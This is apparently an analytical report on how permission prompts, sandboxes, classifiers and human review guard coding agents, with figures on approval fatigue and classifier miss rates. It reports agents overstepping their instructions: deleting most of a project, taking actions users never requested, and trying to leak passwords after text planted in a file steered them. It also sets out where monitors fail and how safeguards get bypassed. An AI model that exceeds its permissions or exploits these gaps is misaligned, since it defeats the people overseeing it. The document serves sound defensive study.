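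## Permissions, sandboxes and human approval as barriers

A team can protect a shared server from an agent that is cleaning up old branches by withholding the server's password, which prevents deletions there, or by having a person or a second model judge each command before it runs.

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, distinguishes between hard and soft enforcement. Hard enforcement is deterministic, like a database that rejects anyone without the right role. Soft enforcement relies on a model, so nobody can guarantee the result. Baracaldo calls a rule that exists only in the agent's prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the agent might not comply.

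Baracaldo advises teams to use hard enforcement wherever they can state a rule precisely. A credential can enforce a precise rule such as "Never delete anything on the server," but somebody has to interpret a less precise one such as "Delete only the branches the user meant," so most pipelines need both kinds of barrier.

| Barrier | How it works | What can open a hole |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credential | Prevents any action the credential does not cover | It covers more than its owner thinks, as at PocketOS, or the agent finds another one |
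| Sandbox | Prevents access to files and networks outside a boundary | Someone turns it off, or the harm happens inside the boundary |
| Backup kept elsewhere | Prevents permanent loss, though not the deletion | The backup job has stopped, or the harm is a leak |
| Approval prompt | A person judges the command | The person is tired, or the command's text hides its effect |
| Classifier | A model judges the command | The request is ambiguous, or the model lacks information about the system |

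### Holes in barriers that prevent

The operating system enforces the limits of Claude Code's optional sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that these limits also apply to any script or program that a command starts, so a harmless-looking command can't escape them by launching something else. But Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with network access can still leak anything it can read, and that an agent can damage any project folder it can write to. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), the company revised its designs after failures that included data leaks through permitted routes.

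People also turn sandboxes off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 41 of them, the sandbox fitted the work badly. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate tests and builds, and the agent's software then offered to rerun the failed command without protection. Repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox altogether. In 77 reports, a rule covered the agent's built-in file tools but not its shell, which could reach the same files.

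Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the harm was reversible, it was permanent in 40% and easy to reverse in 31%. Version control often isn't enough, because it doesn't protect uncommitted work, and git normally keeps its history in a folder that the agent can delete. These percentages describe what people chose to report, so they don't show how often each barrier fails.

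### How people answer permission prompts

Anthropic has published detailed figures on approval prompts in Claude Code. The figures warrant some caution because the company is reporting on its own product and wants customers to let its agents work longer without interruption.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. The company attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who face dozens or hundreds of prompts stop paying close attention. A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but they may reject a plan because they dislike it, not because it is dangerous.

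Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

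Human testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the decline is a comparison between different people. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the decline would reflect that difference between testers rather than fatigue.

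People can do much better than this. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond their instructions. But each person made only 18 decisions, from plain-language descriptions, and seven of the 18 actions overstepped. Someone who often sees objectionable requests has more reason to keep reading them than a developer who has just approved 50 harmless commands.

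According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started with the classifier instead of manual approval.

### Keeping the agent's arguments from the classifier

Anthropic withholds the agent's messages and tool results from the classifier to keep its judgement separate from the agent's. Otherwise the classifier might accept an agent's argument that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. The classifier usually doesn't need the tool results. If text in a file leads the agent to try to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can block the transfer without reading the file, because the user never asked for the passwords to be sent.

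The classifier missed more overeager actions when Anthropic included the agent's messages and tool results in its input. It missed the fewest when given only the tool calls, without the user's messages, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't mentioned overwriting a branch's history. The classifier can still misinterpret ambiguous requests like this, even though its design protects it from the agent's excuses.

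In the March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter flags suspicious commands, and a slower reasoning step can clear those it classifies as harmless. The filter alone missed only 6.6% of the commands it should have flagged, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. By adding the second stage, Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

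Later tests covered other kinds of danger. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate of 81%, which they caution is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

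A perfect score may also be weak evidence that a classifier works. In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the extra safeguards, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative. Automatic review cut the success rate from 19% to 5.8%, so roughly three in ten of the attacks that worked on the unguarded model also got past the review.

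### What a person adds to the classifier

The experiment with 1,053 testers lets readers calculate how much protection a person and the classifier would provide together. Anthropic published the totals for each and reported that 800 commands were blocked only by the classifier and 6 only by the person. Subtraction gives the number that both blocked and the number that neither blocked.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
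|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People missed 86.4% of the commands and the classifier missed 11.0%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 86.4% × 11.0% = 9.5%, or about 100 commands. At these miss rates, the share missed by both could be at most 11.0%, because those commands must be among the 116 that the classifier missed. It could also be zero, because people blocked 143 commands, which could have included all 116.

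Of the commands, 110 (10.4%) got past both the person and the classifier. Adding a person to the classifier would have stopped six more commands, compared with about 16 if their misses had been independent. Adding the classifier to a person would have stopped 800 more. People caught 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked but only 5% of those it missed. That gap would be unlikely by chance if the commands were all different, but Anthropic doesn't say how many distinct commands it used, and a few repeated ones could account for it.

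Dependence between people's misses and the classifier's is a minor problem here compared with how seldom people blocked anything. Fatigue also makes little difference to the combined result. If the misses were independent, the joint miss rate would be 9.1% with people who block 17% of commands and 10.5% with people who block 5%.

The study doesn't measure how people behave when they know that a classifier is also checking. The testers worked in a practice environment, where they had no project of their own to lose. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier is known to be weak on actions that look like something the user requested. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so readers can't compare how much useful work each barrier would have blocked.

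Data from real sessions are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks might explain part of the gap.

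Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is compatible with the experiment if the reviewer reads a few important commands carefully. A reviewer who has been approving commands all afternoon may add almost no protection.

### When one barrier weakens another

The calculation assumes that adding one barrier doesn't change the other's miss rate. This is often false for permission prompts, because people who tire of them change the settings. Anthropic reported that 62% of users had turned on the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

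Smaller studies suggest similar behaviour. Before the experiment in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of the 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

A rule that a user writes to bypass one barrier can also bypass its replacement. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. If auto mode had honored those broad rules, commands could have skipped the classifier that replaces the prompts. The rules were latent conditions because they only became a threat to this barrier once Anthropic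 relied on the classifier. Anthropic noticed the problem and made auto mode ignore the broadest rules.

A careless approval can also make the classifier more likely to miss a later action. In some of the misses that Anthropic examined, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated this as consent to the new one. In such a session, the person and the classifier together could therefore do worse than the 11.0% ceiling.

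A model and a person act as two barriers only if each can stop an action without the other's agreement. In one version of Yan's study, a model decided which actions needed a person's approval. It flagged all seven actions that overstepped, but people then approved 46% of them. If the model could have blocked the actions it flagged, none of the seven would have gone through.

Trust in an earlier safeguard may make people less careful later. Yan had a third group first set rules for categories such as spending money or deleting things. Participants set 81% of these rules to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". When the assistant later asked about an action that overstepped, this group approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for people who had set no rules and approved every action individually.

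Yan treats this comparison as exploratory. It leaves out the most cautious choices, because actions under a "never" rule were blocked without a question. But even when those blocked actions are included, 60% of the overstepping actions went through in the group with rules, so leaving them out doesn't explain the whole difference. Yan also assigned some later participants only to this group, which makes the comparison less reliable than a fully randomised one. Nobody measured whether participants felt safer because they had set rules.

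*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated sessions in which each prompt made the next approval more likely. In these simulations, reducing the number of prompts, an obvious response to fatigue, helped only if the remaining ones concerned the actions that mattered. The size of the effect depended on assumptions about fatigue, not on measurements of people.

### Whether human review can keep up

Code review gives people more time than a permission prompt and lets them read a whole change before accepting it, but it may still become a habit. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' changes to open-source projects. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined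 over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

Better code from the agents could explain some of this, because good changes need fewer comments and deserve more approvals, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar reduction in review in a much larger set of changes. People typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than others, by about 8 percentage points, and human comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half from early 2024. Comments on human-written changes declined too, so trust or distrust of agents can't be the only cause.

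The best evidence against a pessimistic view comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a 28-month study of 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. Monthly code changes per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

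Human review did not keep pace, however. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, and the company increasingly relied on automated review:

| Share of code changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues conclude that the company routed work around human reviewers. The stable share of reversals is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It could mean that AI reviewers replaced people successfully, that the lost human reviews had rarely caught anything serious, or that the unreviewed changes left latent conditions that nothing has triggered yet. Data on security weaknesses or serious incidents would help distinguish these explanations, but He and colleagues had none.

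### Showing a reviewer what a command will do

Even careful reviewers miss some problems because they have the wrong evidence. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent proposes a standard command to remove old build files and recompile a program. In one project the command deletes only those files, but in another a settings file makes it delete the source code and its history. A person or classifier that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

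Wu and colleagues built Caper, which uses a sandbox to give the reviewer better evidence. Caper saves a snapshot, runs the command in a container with no network access, and records any files it changes or secrets it reads. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If it approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason so it can try something safer.

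On 682 development tasks with hidden dangers, agents caused harm in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. On 102 tasks in which the harmful behaviour was inside a tool that the command started, the rates were 7.8% with Caper and at least 35.3% with the other systems. Caper wrongly blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks with a harmless tool. Each system attempted each task once, so small differences between systems could be due to chance, but the gaps between Caper and the other systems are large.

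This arrangement works best for changes to local files. If the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, Caper would record an attempted connection but couldn't show which branches would disappear. The reviewer also depends on the sandbox, because the command runs before the reviewer decides. If the command escaped the container, it could do harm before the reviewer could block it.
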